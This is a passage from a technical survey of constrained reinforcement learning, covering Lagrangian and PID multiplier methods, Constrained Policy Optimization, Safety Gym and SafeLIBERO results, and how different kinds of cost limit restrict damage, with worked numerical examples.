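Abel and colleagues' instruction to choose different actions in two states violates the fifth condition, because the better second action depends on the first. A limit on expected cost violates independence and continuity, and the fast/slow agent with a limit of 0.1 is an example of both. Always going slow is better than always going fast, which exceeds the limit. If each option is mixed with a 90% chance of going slow, the first is still "always slow" and earns 4, but the second goes fast 10% of the time, stays within the limit and earns 4.6. The preference has reversed, which violates independence. Continuity fails because the 10% policy is better than "always slow", which is better than "always fast", yet no lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as "always slow". Any chance of "always fast" puts the lottery over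 the limit and makes it worse than going slow, while a lottery with no such chance is better than going slow.

Haviv's objection to constrained MDPs is the same failure of independence. The agent prefers action b if it starts in state y, but action a if it reaches y when it might have ended up in region 1 instead, even though region 1 is the same whichever action it plans to take in y.

The theorem therefore does not settle whether the problem is with rewards or with limits. Bowling and colleagues say that constrained MDPs do not always fit their notion of a goal. Someone who finds Haviv's agent irrational can agree, and will not mind that no reward reproduces its behaviour. But independence is a poor condition for a shared budget, such as the repair budget for a fleet of rovers, because how much risk one rover should take depends on how many others are likely to need repair.

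A limit of zero on a cost that is never negative is a milder case. If policies are ranked first by lower cost and then by higher reward, the preferences satisfy independence and violate only continuity. This is why a large penalty on the cost yields the best policy but cannot reproduce the whole ranking.

### What average reward adds

Most of these results concern discounted reward or several kinds of reward at once. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including average reward. It uses the strict test, under which one way is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of memoryless policies that the other can. The paper settles the comparison for all 289 ordered pairs.

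Average reward and discounted reward can each express objectives that the other can't. The average reward of the robot on the cliff path drops from 1 to 0 if it repeatedly runs even the slightest risk of a fall. A discounted return can't jump like this, because a tiny change in the policy changes it only slightly. But average reward ranks two policies equally if they differ only for a limited time, as the earlier examples of one-off damage showed.

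Subramani and colleagues also included rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements such as "always stay on the path" and "eventually reach the goal". The objective is then to maximise the probability that the whole run obeys the rule.

| Objective | A difference it can express | A difference it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | Losses that happen once, early in a run | A sudden drop in value between no risk and the slightest repeated risk |
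| Average reward | The same sudden drop | Anything that stops mattering after a limited time |
| LTL rule | Both of the above | Three grades of success in an environment without randomness, since each run either obeys the rule or does not |

Some of the most general objectives on the list allow any rule for combining the expected totals of several rewards, including a ranking by limits. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise these objectives in general, but a linear program can solve one special case, the constrained MDP. They did not study which of the 17 objectives are practical to train on, and they considered only memoryless policies.

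### Rules about "always" and "eventually"

A rule such as "never enter the room" resembles a limit of zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), average reward can replace such a rule if the reward has memory, meaning that it can depend on earlier steps. In the paper's example, a car can stay at home or drive to a petrol station and back, and it should visit the station exactly once. A car that follows this rule eventually stays at home for good, so its long-run average is the reward for a step at home. A car that never visits the station has the same average, so no reward without memory can tell the two apart.

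A reward machine fixes this. It has a finite number of internal states, and after each step it updates its current state and uses that state to set the reward. Here it needs three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one. The reward is 1 per step in the one-visit state and 0 otherwise. A car that visits once now has an average reward of 1, and all others have an average of 0.

For a general rule, the machine runs an automaton that tracks how much of the rule the run has fulfilled. A run that obeys the rule almost surely ends in a set of states where the agent can stay for ever and keep obeying it. The construction picks out smaller sets with only one permitted action in each state, because an agent given a reward of 1 throughout the original set might circle in a part that does not fulfil the rule. Only runs that eventually commit to one of these smaller sets get an average reward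 of 1, so maximising the average also maximises the probability of obeying the rule. This works for all LTL rules and for the wider class of ω-regular rules, and the designer does not need to know the transition probabilities.

No such translation into discounted reward exists, even with a reward machine. Suppose a robot should eventually reach a charging point and can choose between two actions. The careful action reaches it with probability q on each step and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The quick action reaches it at once with probability 1 − p and otherwise causes an irreversible fall. The designer has to fix the reward before knowing p and q. If both are zero, only the quick action ever arrives, so it must have a strictly higher discounted return. If p and q are instead positive but tiny, the returns hardly change, so the quick action's return is still higher. But repeating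 the careful action is now certain to get the robot there eventually, while the quick action might not, so maximising discounted return selects the wrong action.

The mistake can be large. Suppose the charging point gives a reward of 1 per step, γ is 0.99, q is one in 10,000 and p is one half. The careful action has a return of 0.98 and the quick action 49.5, so a robot maximising discounted return chooses the quick action, despite its even chance of falling. The average rewards are 1 and 0.5, which equal the probabilities of arriving. A γ closer to 1 would correct this case, but a smaller q would require a γ closer still.

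The jump that lets average reward express these rules also makes them hard to learn. No algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a bounded amount of experience, either for LTL rules or for average reward. The 2024 paper proves that an agent can still learn an optimal policy in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems. The proof makes no assumptions about how the states connect, because adding the memory usually produces a multichain MDP, in which some decisions are irreversible.

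Another restriction is that the translation covers only the rule. A constrained problem also has a reward to maximise, and if the designer adds it to the rewards from the machine, they must again decide how to weight the two.

### The case that reward is enough

Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising a single reward is enough to drive most behaviour in natural and artificial intelligence, and Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that general AI needs several rewards. Even if every counterexample so far is right, there is still a good case for using a single reward.

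Most of the counterexamples rely on a reward that cannot depend on past steps. If the fast/slow agent's state counts the slow steps since the last fast one, the reward can be 10 for a fast step that follows at least nine slow ones and −100 for any other fast step. The best policy then goes fast on every tenth step and averages 4.6 per step, the same as the constrained optimum. This policy is deterministic and keeps to the limit in every run, whereas the original limit applied only to expected cost. Bowling and colleagues likewise let the designer compute the reward from more information than the agent observes.

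A reward may also change during training. Problems with limits belong to a larger class in which the designer maximises a concave function of the occupancy measure, or equivalently minimises a convex one. Zahavy and colleagues showed in 2021 that no fixed Markov reward captures these problems in general. But an agent can solve them by playing a game against an opponent that keeps changing the reward, and at every moment it faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Szepesvári similarly thinks that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems with limits, but that algorithms for single rewards remain useful because a second process can adjust the weights while they run. He takes this as a reason to understand the single-reward problem thoroughly before turning to harder ones.

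These are good reasons to think that reward can drive almost any behaviour. But a designer also has to write the reward down in advance, and here limits have a clear advantage. In the data centre, the 5% limit on high fans would stay the same in a cooler or hotter place, but the correct weight would change. It was 1.75 on the assumption that low fans end half of all hot minutes. It would be 0.5 in a cooler place where they end 70%, and 4.25 in a hotter place where they end only 30%. A controller that kept a weight of 1.75 would never use high fans in the cooler place. In the hotter one it would use them in every hot minute, or 10% of the time, which is twice the limit.

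## Algorithms that learn under constraints, and how well they keep to them

A weight of 1.75 on high fans was right in one climate and wrong in two others. Under a limit, the learning algorithm has to find the weight itself, usually while it is still learning the policy. The most common way to do this, the Lagrangian method, alternates between two steps. The policy step improves the policy on a single reward, r − λc, with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The multiplier step measures the cost C of the current policy and sets

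λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − b))

where b is the limit and η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy has cost to spare. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case η = 0. Researchers also call such methods primal-dual, because the policy is the "primal" variable and the multiplier the "dual" one.

### A run that never settles

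In the fast/slow example, an agent that goes fast on a share x of its steps earns 4 + 6x at a cost of x, and the cost limit is 0.1. The solution is x = 0.1 with λ = 6. The penalised score changes with x at a rate of 6 − λ, so a policy step of size 0.1 adds 0.1 × (6 − λ) to x. Let η be 10, and start with x = 0.2 and λ = 6.

| Round | λ before | Share of fast steps x (also the cost) | Reward | λ after |
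|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 4.0 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 6 |

Round 7 repeats round 1, and the cycle continues forever. Its averages are exactly right, with a reward of 4.6 and a cost of 0.1. But the policy reaches the correct mix only in rounds 2 and 5, and leaves it immediately because λ is then 7 or 5. In rounds 1 and 6 the agent incurs twice the permitted cost.

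The cost oscillates because λ is a running total of past violations, so it stays high after a violation has ended. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as integral control, in which a controller responds to accumulated error. Poorly tuned integral controllers are known to produce such cycles, with the control signal lagging the quantity it controls by about a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues saw cost overshoot or oscillate, and settle slowly, in most of the simulated robot tasks on which they tried the method.

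### Which variable has to move slowly

Here the policy and the multiplier λ change at similar speeds. The convergence proofs that Stooke and colleagues cite require λ to change much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy is always close to the best one for the current λ. Stooke and colleagues note that, in practice, the agent may then go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

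*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the more basic objection that the policy can keep switching even if the agent finds the best policy for the current λ before every multiplier step. The fast/slow agent would then always go fast when λ is below 6 and always go slow when λ is above 6. With η = 1 and λ = 5.95, one fast round raises λ to 6.85, and nine slow rounds bring it back to 5.95. A smaller η keeps λ closer to 6, but the policy still switches between always fast and always slow.

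Szepesvári recommends the opposite, with λ changing quickly and the policy slowly. In a constrained problem, a policy's value is its score under the multiplier that is worst for it. If λ adjusts to each small change in the policy, the policy in effect climbs the gradient of that worst-case score, which is highest at the constrained optimum. He simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the best policy takes each action half the time. With step sizes of 1/k for the policy and the larger 1/√k for λ, where k counts the updates, the policy converged to one half. With the step sizes swapped, λ converged but the policy kept swinging between its extremes.

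He also reported that nearly all papers on constrained MDPs that use two speeds make λ the slow variable. He said his own version still oscillated and converged slowly, and that he had not seen a complete analysis of it. Which variable is slow matters less when a deterministic policy solves the problem. With a limit of zero, for example, the best policy for any large enough λ also solves the constrained problem.

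### Damping the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues kept the Lagrangian method but changed how λ responds. Let Δ be the current violation C − b, let I be the running total of violations, which cannot fall below zero, and let D be the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. Their rule is

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

where the three K's are strengths that the designer chooses. This is a PID controller, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. With K_P = K_D = 0 it is the ordinary Lagrangian method. The proportional term raises λ as soon as the policy breaks the limit, and lowers it as soon as the violation ends. The derivative term raises λ while cost is still climbing towards the limit, which an ordinary multiplier cannot do.

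With a proportional term added (K_P = 10), the fast/slow run settles by round 3, starting again from x = 0.2 and λ = 6 with K_I = 10. After round 1 the integral part is 7 and the proportional part is 1, so λ is 8. In round 2 the agent stops going fast, and λ drops to 5. In round 3 it goes fast 10% of the time, and λ is 6. These values of K_I and K_P suit the example perfectly, but in general the proportional term lets λ change without waiting for the running total to unwind.

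A large λ would make the policy change too much in one step, so Stooke and colleagues divide the penalised objective by 1 + λ. They also train separate networks to predict reward and cost, because a single network trained on r − λc would have to relearn its predictions whenever λ changed.

### Keeping the multiplier running after training

An operator could also accept the oscillation and use all the policies. In the training run with one fast round in every ten, this would mean saving the ten policies and picking one at random for each later run, much as the two-room robot picked its room once at the start. The limit then holds on average over those later runs, but not in every one. Saving many neural networks is inconvenient, and averaging their parameters into one network doesn't average their behaviour.

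*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proposed a single policy that takes λ as an input alongside the state. During training, the algorithm draws states and values of λ at random and rewards the agent with r − λ(c − b), so any standard method can learn the policy. In operation, λ starts at zero. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, called an epoch, measures its cost, updates λ by the usual rule and continues with the new value.

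One example is a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a place between them. Choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step is optimal. No fixed weights on the three places can ensure that the robot learns this behaviour. If the weights keep changing, the weight on a neglected region grows until the robot goes there.

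They proved that the long-run average cost then meets the limit with probability one, and that the expected average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest difference between the cost of one step and the limit. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly within the limits, that costs are bounded, and that each epoch's average cost is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run cost. A variant in their appendix replaces the last condition with a suitable choice of epoch length.

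For the fast/slow agent with η = 1, the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 4.6 − 0.405. The agent violates the constraint early on, because λ starts at zero and the agent goes fast for the first seven epochs. As long as λ stays above zero, λ/η equals the total excess cost so far, measured in epochs, so if λ hovers around 6, an excess of about six epochs remains. This excess becomes negligible per step as the run goes on. With η = 0.1, the reward guarantee is ten times tighter, but the permanent excess is about sixty epochs. The theorem also doesn't identify a single good policy. If the operator freezes λ, the agent either always goes fast or always goes slow.

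### Zero duality gap

All these methods rely on the right λ leading to the constrained optimum. The linear program justifies this for finite problems. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) extended the justification in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* to discounted problems with continuous states and actions, such as a robot's joint angles and motor torques. The function d(λ) gives the highest Lagrangian score that any policy achieves at λ, and the duality gap is the difference between the smallest value of d(λ) and the best reward within the limits. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero, meaning that strong duality holds, if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition).

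The proof uses the best reward P(b) as a function of the limit b. Mixing the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits, in any proportion, gives the occupancy measure of some memoryless policy, whose reward and cost are the same mixture of the original ones. The best reward at the intermediate limit is therefore at least as high as the mixture of the two best rewards, which means that P(b) is concave, curving downwards. At each point, a straight line can touch a concave curve without passing below it, and the slope of that line is the multiplier, as it was for the fast/slow agent.

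This covers all possible policies, whereas a neural network can represent only some. Paternain and colleagues showed that little is lost if the network can imitate any policy closely. If its action probabilities differ from the target's by at most ε in total in every state, the two occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1−γ). The largest possible difference is 2. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 1 at γ = 0.99 but 10 at γ = 0.999, which is too large to be informative. The result is therefore weakest for the long horizons that matter most in continuing tasks.

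Computing d(λ) also means solving a full reinforcement learning problem to optimality, which training rarely achieves. Even when the duality gap is zero, the dual gives the right value but may not give the right policy, as in the tie at λ = 6.

The gap can reappear if the designer is unsure of the transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* studies agents that must stay within a limit even in the worst of a range of possible environments.

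*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which one transition probability is known only to lie in an interval. The duality gap is positive and disappears when the interval shrinks to a single number. The concavity proof fails with an uncertain transition probability because each policy has its own worst case, so mixing two policies no longer mixes their rewards and costs.

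### Constrained Policy Optimization

The Lagrangian method corrects a violation after it has happened. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to prevent violations by checking the limit before each change of policy. Their algorithm, CPO, builds on TRPO, and the trust region is the set of policies within TRPO's limit on each update. From data collected with the current policy, CPO estimates the advantage of each action for reward and, separately, for cost. It then picks the policy in the trust region with the largest predicted gain in reward whose predicted cost is within the limit. The predicted cost is

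C(πₖ) + (1/(1−γ)) · Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) adv_c(s, a)

where πₖ is the current policy, d(s) its discounted share of time in state s, and adv_c the advantage for cost.

With a single state the prediction is exact. A fast/slow agent that starts out always slow would raise its share of fast steps to 10% and stop there. With several states the prediction can be wrong because, like the forecasts of average reward, it relies on the old policy's state shares. In the long-run version of the data centre, suppose the old policy always keeps the fans low and high-fan minutes are limited to 5%. The system is hot one minute in six under that policy, so running the fans high in 30% of hot minutes is predicted to reach the limit. The true figure is 4.2%, because hot spells become shorter. Here the error keeps the agent within the limit, but a new policy that visits states that use up the limit more often can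 exceed it.

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the error. After one update, the cost is at most

b + √(2δ) · γ · ε_c / (1−γ)²

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε_c is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_c = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If a step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never be more than 100, so for these settings the bound says nothing.

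A stricter version of the update guarantees that every policy stays within the limits and that the return never falls, provided that the initial policy is within the limits and the estimates are exact. It adds a safety margin to the predicted cost that grows with the distance from the old policy. For discount factors close to 1, the margin is so large that the policy hardly changes, so CPO uses a trust region instead. For networks with thousands of parameters, CPO only approximately solves the trust-region update. The guarantee that every policy nearly satisfies the constraints therefore applies only to the idealised algorithm, and only experiments can show how well the practical one keeps to them.

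### Safety Gym

In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such algorithms. As Stooke and colleagues describe it, a robot moves across an open floor towards a goal, with a small reward for progress and a large one for arriving. A new goal then appears, and this repeats until the episode ends at 1,000 steps. The robots range from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. Hazards are placed at random, often on the way to the goal. Touching one incurs a cost but does not necessarily slow the robot down. The robot senses hazards and goals only through a coarse, lidar-like sensor. Harder levels have more hazards and more kinds of them.

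Ray and colleagues found that simple Lagrangian versions of standard algorithms matched or outperformed CPO, which counts against CPO's added complexity. Achiam, who led the work on CPO, also co-wrote the PID paper, which set out to improve the Lagrangian method.

The experiments used PPO with limits of 25 to 200 on the total cost of an episode. The aim was to keep to the limit throughout training, and the main measure was the sum of all violations over the run. On a task in which Doggo presses buttons, the ordinary Lagrangian method oscillated at all four limits tested, from 50 to 200, and adding a proportional term damped the oscillations. Raising η in the ordinary method also removed them, but it reduced the reward because λ swung between extremes and gave the agent little chance to learn the task. With a proportional term, rewards stayed high over a wide range of settings. The derivative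 term removed the overshoot and slowed the rise of the cost as it approached the limit.

PID control is also sensitive to the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, the right λ is ten times larger too, and a controller tuned for the old scale responds too weakly. To correct for this, Stooke and colleagues scaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. On the simplest task, with a cost limit of 25, learning was then nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

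Later evidence for the PID rule is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) compared several methods on a Safety Gym-style task in which a car drives to a goal. These included its own method, which adds the remaining cost budget to the state, and CVaR-Lagrangian, which penalises the worst runs more than the average run. All the figures come from the training run.

| Method | Reward | Mean cost | Cost at the 90th percentile |
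|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 |

*Saute RL* found no significant difference between the PID rule and the plain multiplier across its tasks, even after considerable tuning, and none of the Lagrangian algorithms converged on the Reacher task. More strikingly, the table shows that the three methods with an expected-cost limit each reduced the cost during training only a little, compared with an agent under no limit.

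### Limits on average cost

CPO and most Lagrangian methods limit a discounted cost, which may be a poor measure of the long-run average cost. CPO's theory does not carry over directly to the average-cost setting, because its bound on constraint violations grows without limit as γ approaches 1. *ACPO* (2023) drew on CPO and ATRPO to introduce a version for average reward and average cost. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes ACPO as the first practical policy optimisation algorithm for such problems, with its own performance bounds and a new line search, which shortens an update until it meets the requirements.

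On Point-Gather, where a simple robot collects objects, ACPO kept almost exactly to the cost limit. Its average reward was at first similar to that of CPO and its successor PCPO, but ended 52.5% above CPO's and 36.1% above PCPO's. In two larger traffic tasks, Grid and Bottleneck, it got more reward than both but broke the limit more often than in Point-Gather. *ACPO* also reports that average-reward and standard algorithms with a Lagrange multiplier gave unsatisfactory results. The comparison with CPO somewhat favours ACPO, because the score is average reward, which ACPO maximises and CPO does not.

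Other work studies how fast an agent can learn in the worst case. Two totals measure this over T steps: the regret, or reward lost compared with the best policy within the limit, and the violation, or cost in excess of the limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) reviews the results for weakly communicating problems. Both totals grew as T^(3/4) for a primal-dual algorithm from 2023, and as T^(2/3) for one from early 2026 by Yu, Baek and Lee. Ignoring constants, each total averages 0.032 per step over a million steps for the first algorithm and 0.01 for the second. The best possible rate is √T, or 0.001 per step, but earlier algorithms that achieved it in this setting had to solve planning problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

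The moving multiplier is again the obstacle. The fastest algorithms for average reward without limits work because their value estimates change little from one round of planning to the next. Each new λ changes the reward, and with it all the values. Yu and colleagues therefore removed λ and put the accumulated excess cost z into the state. The agent's reward for a step is

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the excess after the step. The function Φ is zero while there is no excess, then rises as a parabola, Λz²/(2W), and continues as a straight line with slope Λ once z is above W. The slope of Φ plays the part of the multiplier, so the penalty grows with the excess but never exceeds Λ. When the agent adds up its rewards, all the intermediate values of Φ cancel. What remains is the original reward minus Φ of the final excess.

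For the fast/slow agent, let Λ = 12 and W = 20. Each extra fast step earns 6 more than a slow one, so going fast is worthwhile until the slope of Φ reaches 6, which happens at an excess of 10. Over a million steps, the best plan therefore contains ten fast steps too many, a violation of 0.00001 per step. The reward function never changes, so the methods for problems without limits apply, and both totals grow as √T.

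This is more a theoretical advance than a usable algorithm. It works only with tables, and it needs to know in advance the rewards and costs, the spread of the optimal biases, and the amount by which some policy can stay below the limit. The number of operations grows as S²A·T^(5/2) for S states and A actions, which for two states, two actions and a million steps is about 8 × 10¹⁵. The proof also assumes that a memoryless optimal policy exists, so it does not cover the robot that should spend 10% of its time in one room and 90% in the other without moving. Because low-cost steps offset high-cost ones in the violation total, a small total does not mean that the agent kept to the limit in every week of training.

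For policies with general parameters, such as neural networks, Yu and colleagues cite results from 2024 and 2026 that need stronger assumptions about how the states connect. These results also include an error term that can grow in proportion to T, in which case the average loss per step never shrinks to zero.

### Diffusion policies

Most of the robot experiments above use Gaussian policies, which choose actions around a single centre. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, such a policy cannot easily cover both routes without also covering the actions in between, which lead to a collision. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps, so it can spread its probability over several separate groups of actions.

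Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, used the Lagrangian to guide the refinement, so that actions with a good balance of reward and cost become more likely. Used directly, this failed. Early in training the cost estimates are poor, λ fluctuates, and the refinement steps follow an erratic landscape towards actions with high reward and high cost. Their algorithm, ALGD, adds a quadratic term, which replaces λ with

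max(0, λ + ρ × (estimated cost − limit))

as the effective weight on cost, where ρ is a fixed strength. This is close to a proportional term, since the weight responds to the current excess at once, and Stooke and colleagues had noted the similarity between the two devices.

The extra term generally changes the optimal policy's distribution, although Cheng and colleagues state that it does not. In their formula, the term is zero only for actions whose estimated cost equals the limit, or when λ and the excess together give no penalty.

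 The second case arises only when λ is zero and the action costs less than the limit.

Experiments with ALGD used Safety Gym tasks and MuJoCo tasks with a speed limit, and reported costs in testing and training separately. In testing, ALGD kept within the cost limit on every task and earned rewards competitive with the best alternatives. Several Lagrangian algorithms earned high rewards but broke the limit substantially on HalfCheetah and on the two tasks in which a point robot presses buttons. A method that confines the robot to a set of states it has estimated to be safe kept costs low but earned little. SAC with the same quadratic term and a Gaussian policy did not improve consistently, which suggests that ALGD's gain comes from combining that term with its own kind of policy. During training, ALGD's costs were lower and steadier than those of the other algorithms, and it came down to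 the limit sooner. It still exceeded the limit early in training, so it is unsuitable for a robot that must never do so while learning.

### Robot models that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. SafeVLA (2025) trained such a model under a limit on cost. *SafeDojo* (2026) does this without trial and error on the physical robot. It trains a second model to predict video of the result of a series of commands, then trains the robot model inside these predictions. One classifier estimates from the predicted frames how far the task has succeeded, and another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of an attempt is the mean of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and it is limited to 0.2. For each situation the algorithm compares 16 attempts, favours those with above-average reward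 and below-average cost, and adjusts λ with η = 0.05.

The benchmark, SafeLIBERO, simulates tasks for a robot arm among obstacles. The obstacles are near the target object at level I, and farther away but in the arm's path at level II. None of the methods trained on level II. The table gives the percentage of attempts that completed the task and the percentage that completed it without any collision.

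| Method | Level I: completed | Level I: completed without collision | Level II: completed | Level II: completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of collision-free examples | 52.1 | 39.0 | 52.1 | 43.4 |
| PPO, reward only | 54.1 | 39.9 | 52.1 | 43.3 |
| Safety filter on the commands (AEGIS) | 32.4 | 28.5 | 33.1 | 30.5 |
| Video prediction, reward only (WMPO) | 60.6 | 44.9 | 55.8 | 46.1 |
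| SafeVLA | 54.3 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 | 53.3 | 57.0 | 49.6 |

SafeDojo clearly leads at level I and ties with SafeVLA at level II. Constraints helped in both cases, since SafeVLA completes about as many level I tasks as PPO with fewer collisions. But about one in six of SafeDojo's completed level I tasks still involved a collision, although the final model's mean predicted cost was 0.101, half the limit. The limit applies to the classifier's estimate in predicted video, and *SafeDojo* states that meeting it does not show that the robot meets a limit on real collisions.

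In this experiment, the method behaved much like a well-chosen fixed penalty. The starting value of its adaptive multiplier, λ, matters a great deal because training consists of only 20 to 100 updates. At a predicted cost of 0.1, λ falls by 0.005 per update, so 20 updates take it from 0.2 to 0.1. On one task, the share of attempts completed without a collision was 38% with an initial λ of 0.1, 58% with 0.2, 48% with 0.3 and 26% with 0.6. The designers therefore had to search for the starting value, as they would have for a fixed penalty. Keeping λ fixed at 0.3 lowered the collision-free share from 48% to 46%, and raised the share of completed tasks from 60% to 68%.

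Collisions during training happened only in simulation. For each group of tasks, the video model and the contact classifier learned from 1,500 simulated attempts, half with collisions. The physical robot contributed 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. On five tasks with a real arm, SafeDojo completed 76% of attempts, and 70% without a collision. This was the best average of the methods compared, but the number of trials was small.

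## What different kinds of constraint guarantee about behaviour

A policy can meet a cost limit and still cause harm, as the collisions of SafeDojo's robot arm showed. The guarantee depends on how the limit combines the costs of many steps and many runs into one number.

### Six ways to limit the same damage

Suppose a machine runs forever, and its cost on each step, cₜ, is the damage it does. It can follow one of four policies. "Scratch" does 1 unit of damage on the first step and none afterwards. "Gamble" has a 1% chance of doing 100 units on the first step and does none afterwards. "Delay" is certain to do 100 units on step 1,000. "Leak" does 0.01 units on every step. The table shows each policy's score on the quantity that each limit restricts, with a dagger where the policy breaks the limit. A state is unsafe if the machine has done more than 10 units of damage in total by that point.

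| Kind of limit | Requirement | Scratch | Gamble | Delay | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σₜ cₜ] ≤ 1 | 1 | 1 | 100† | Infinite† |
| Long-run average cost | limₙ→∞ (1/n) E[Σₜ cₜ] ≤ 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01† |
| Discounted cost (γ = 0.99) | E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.004 | 1 |
| Probability of violation | P(some Sₜ is unsafe) ≤ 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 1† | 1† |
| Worst tail of outcomes | Mean total cost of the worst 5% of runs ≤ 5 | 1 | 20† | 100† | Infinite† |
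| Every state visited | P(cₜ ≤ 1 for every t) = 1 (largest cost of a single step shown) | 1 | 100† | 100† | 0.01 |

Gamble and Scratch both meet the limit on expected total cost. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality guarantees that the chance of a run's total cost reaching k times the limit is at most 1/k. With a limit of 1, the chance of a run doing at least 100 units of damage is therefore at most 1%. Gamble reaches that bound, so an operator of 1,000 such machines should expect about ten wrecks.

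A limit on expected cost can produce the same pattern even when the environment has no randomness. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses a double-pendulum task designed so that doing the task well raises the safety cost. Agents trained with CPO, or with TRPO and a Lagrange multiplier, learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but some runs resembled those of an agent with no limit.

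The long-run average is zero for every policy except Leak, so even an average limit of zero allows all the others. For the same reason, an average-reward agent accepted one-off damage in exchange for a tiny permanent gain. An average limit suits harms that recur, such as wear or emissions.

All four policies meet the discounted limit. With γ = 0.99, damage of 100 units counts as 1 if it comes about 458 steps later, and the agent can offset each further tenfold increase in damage by delaying it another 229 steps. The limit also treats certain damage in 458 steps as equivalent to a 1% chance of the same damage now. This is correct if the machine has a 1% chance of stopping on each step, but badly wrong otherwise.

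A limit on the probability of violation rules out Delay and Leak but allows Gamble, even if the damage were a million units. It also becomes harder to meet as runs get longer, since a risk of 0.1% per step amounts to 63% over 1,000 steps. Wachi and colleagues note that such limits are difficult to handle directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of steps in unsafe states instead. This number is never smaller than the probability of entering an unsafe state, so keeping it below a limit keeps the probability below that limit too. But the substitute can be very strict. If a robot that enters an unsafe area typically spends 50 steps there, a limit of 0.05 expected steps allows it to enter only once in 1,000 runs, while a limit of 0.05 on the probability would allow it to enter once in 20.

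The tail limit restricts what researchers call the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a run's total cost C and a share α of worst runs, it is

CVaR = min over ν of ( ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / α )

For Gamble with α = 0.05, the minimum is at ν = 0 and equals 1/0.05 = 20. The worst 5% of runs include all the disasters, and a fifth of those runs are disasters. The minimum is 100 with α = 0.01, and 1, the ordinary expected cost, with α = 1. A designer can use α to move gradually from the average case to the worst case. But a limit of 5 on the worst 5% still allows a gamble with a 0.25% chance of 100 units of damage.

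A limit on every state visited excludes Gamble and Delay but accepts Leak. It rules out any single large harm but lets small ones add up without end. It also avoids Haviv's objection, because what the agent may do in a state doesn't depend on what might have happened elsewhere. However, often no policy can meet such a limit. For example, the data centre's operator could never satisfy a rule against hot minutes.

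Algorithms also differ in when they aim to meet their limits. According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms for limits on total cost usually aim to meet them once training has converged, whereas algorithms for limits on every step usually try to meet them during training as well. An agent trained on previously recorded data can't break a limit during training, because it doesn't act while it learns.

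### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

A limit on the total cost of every run lies between the expected total and the limit on every state:

P(Σₜ cₜ ≤ b) = 1

If costs are never negative, a run that finishes within its budget was within it at every earlier step. The total limit is therefore equivalent to a limit on every step that shrinks as the agent spends, because the next cost may not exceed what remains of the budget. Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented" reinforcement learning, relies on this. It adds the remaining budget z to the state, starting at z = b, and updates it after every step:

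z ← (z − c) / γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for cost. With a budget of 5 and γ_c = 0.9, a cost of 1 leaves 4, which is enough for a cost of 4.44 on the next step. Sootla and colleagues set γ_c to 1 in their experiments, so the budget simply counts down. Once z is negative, the agent receives a fixed penalty on every step in place of its usual reward.

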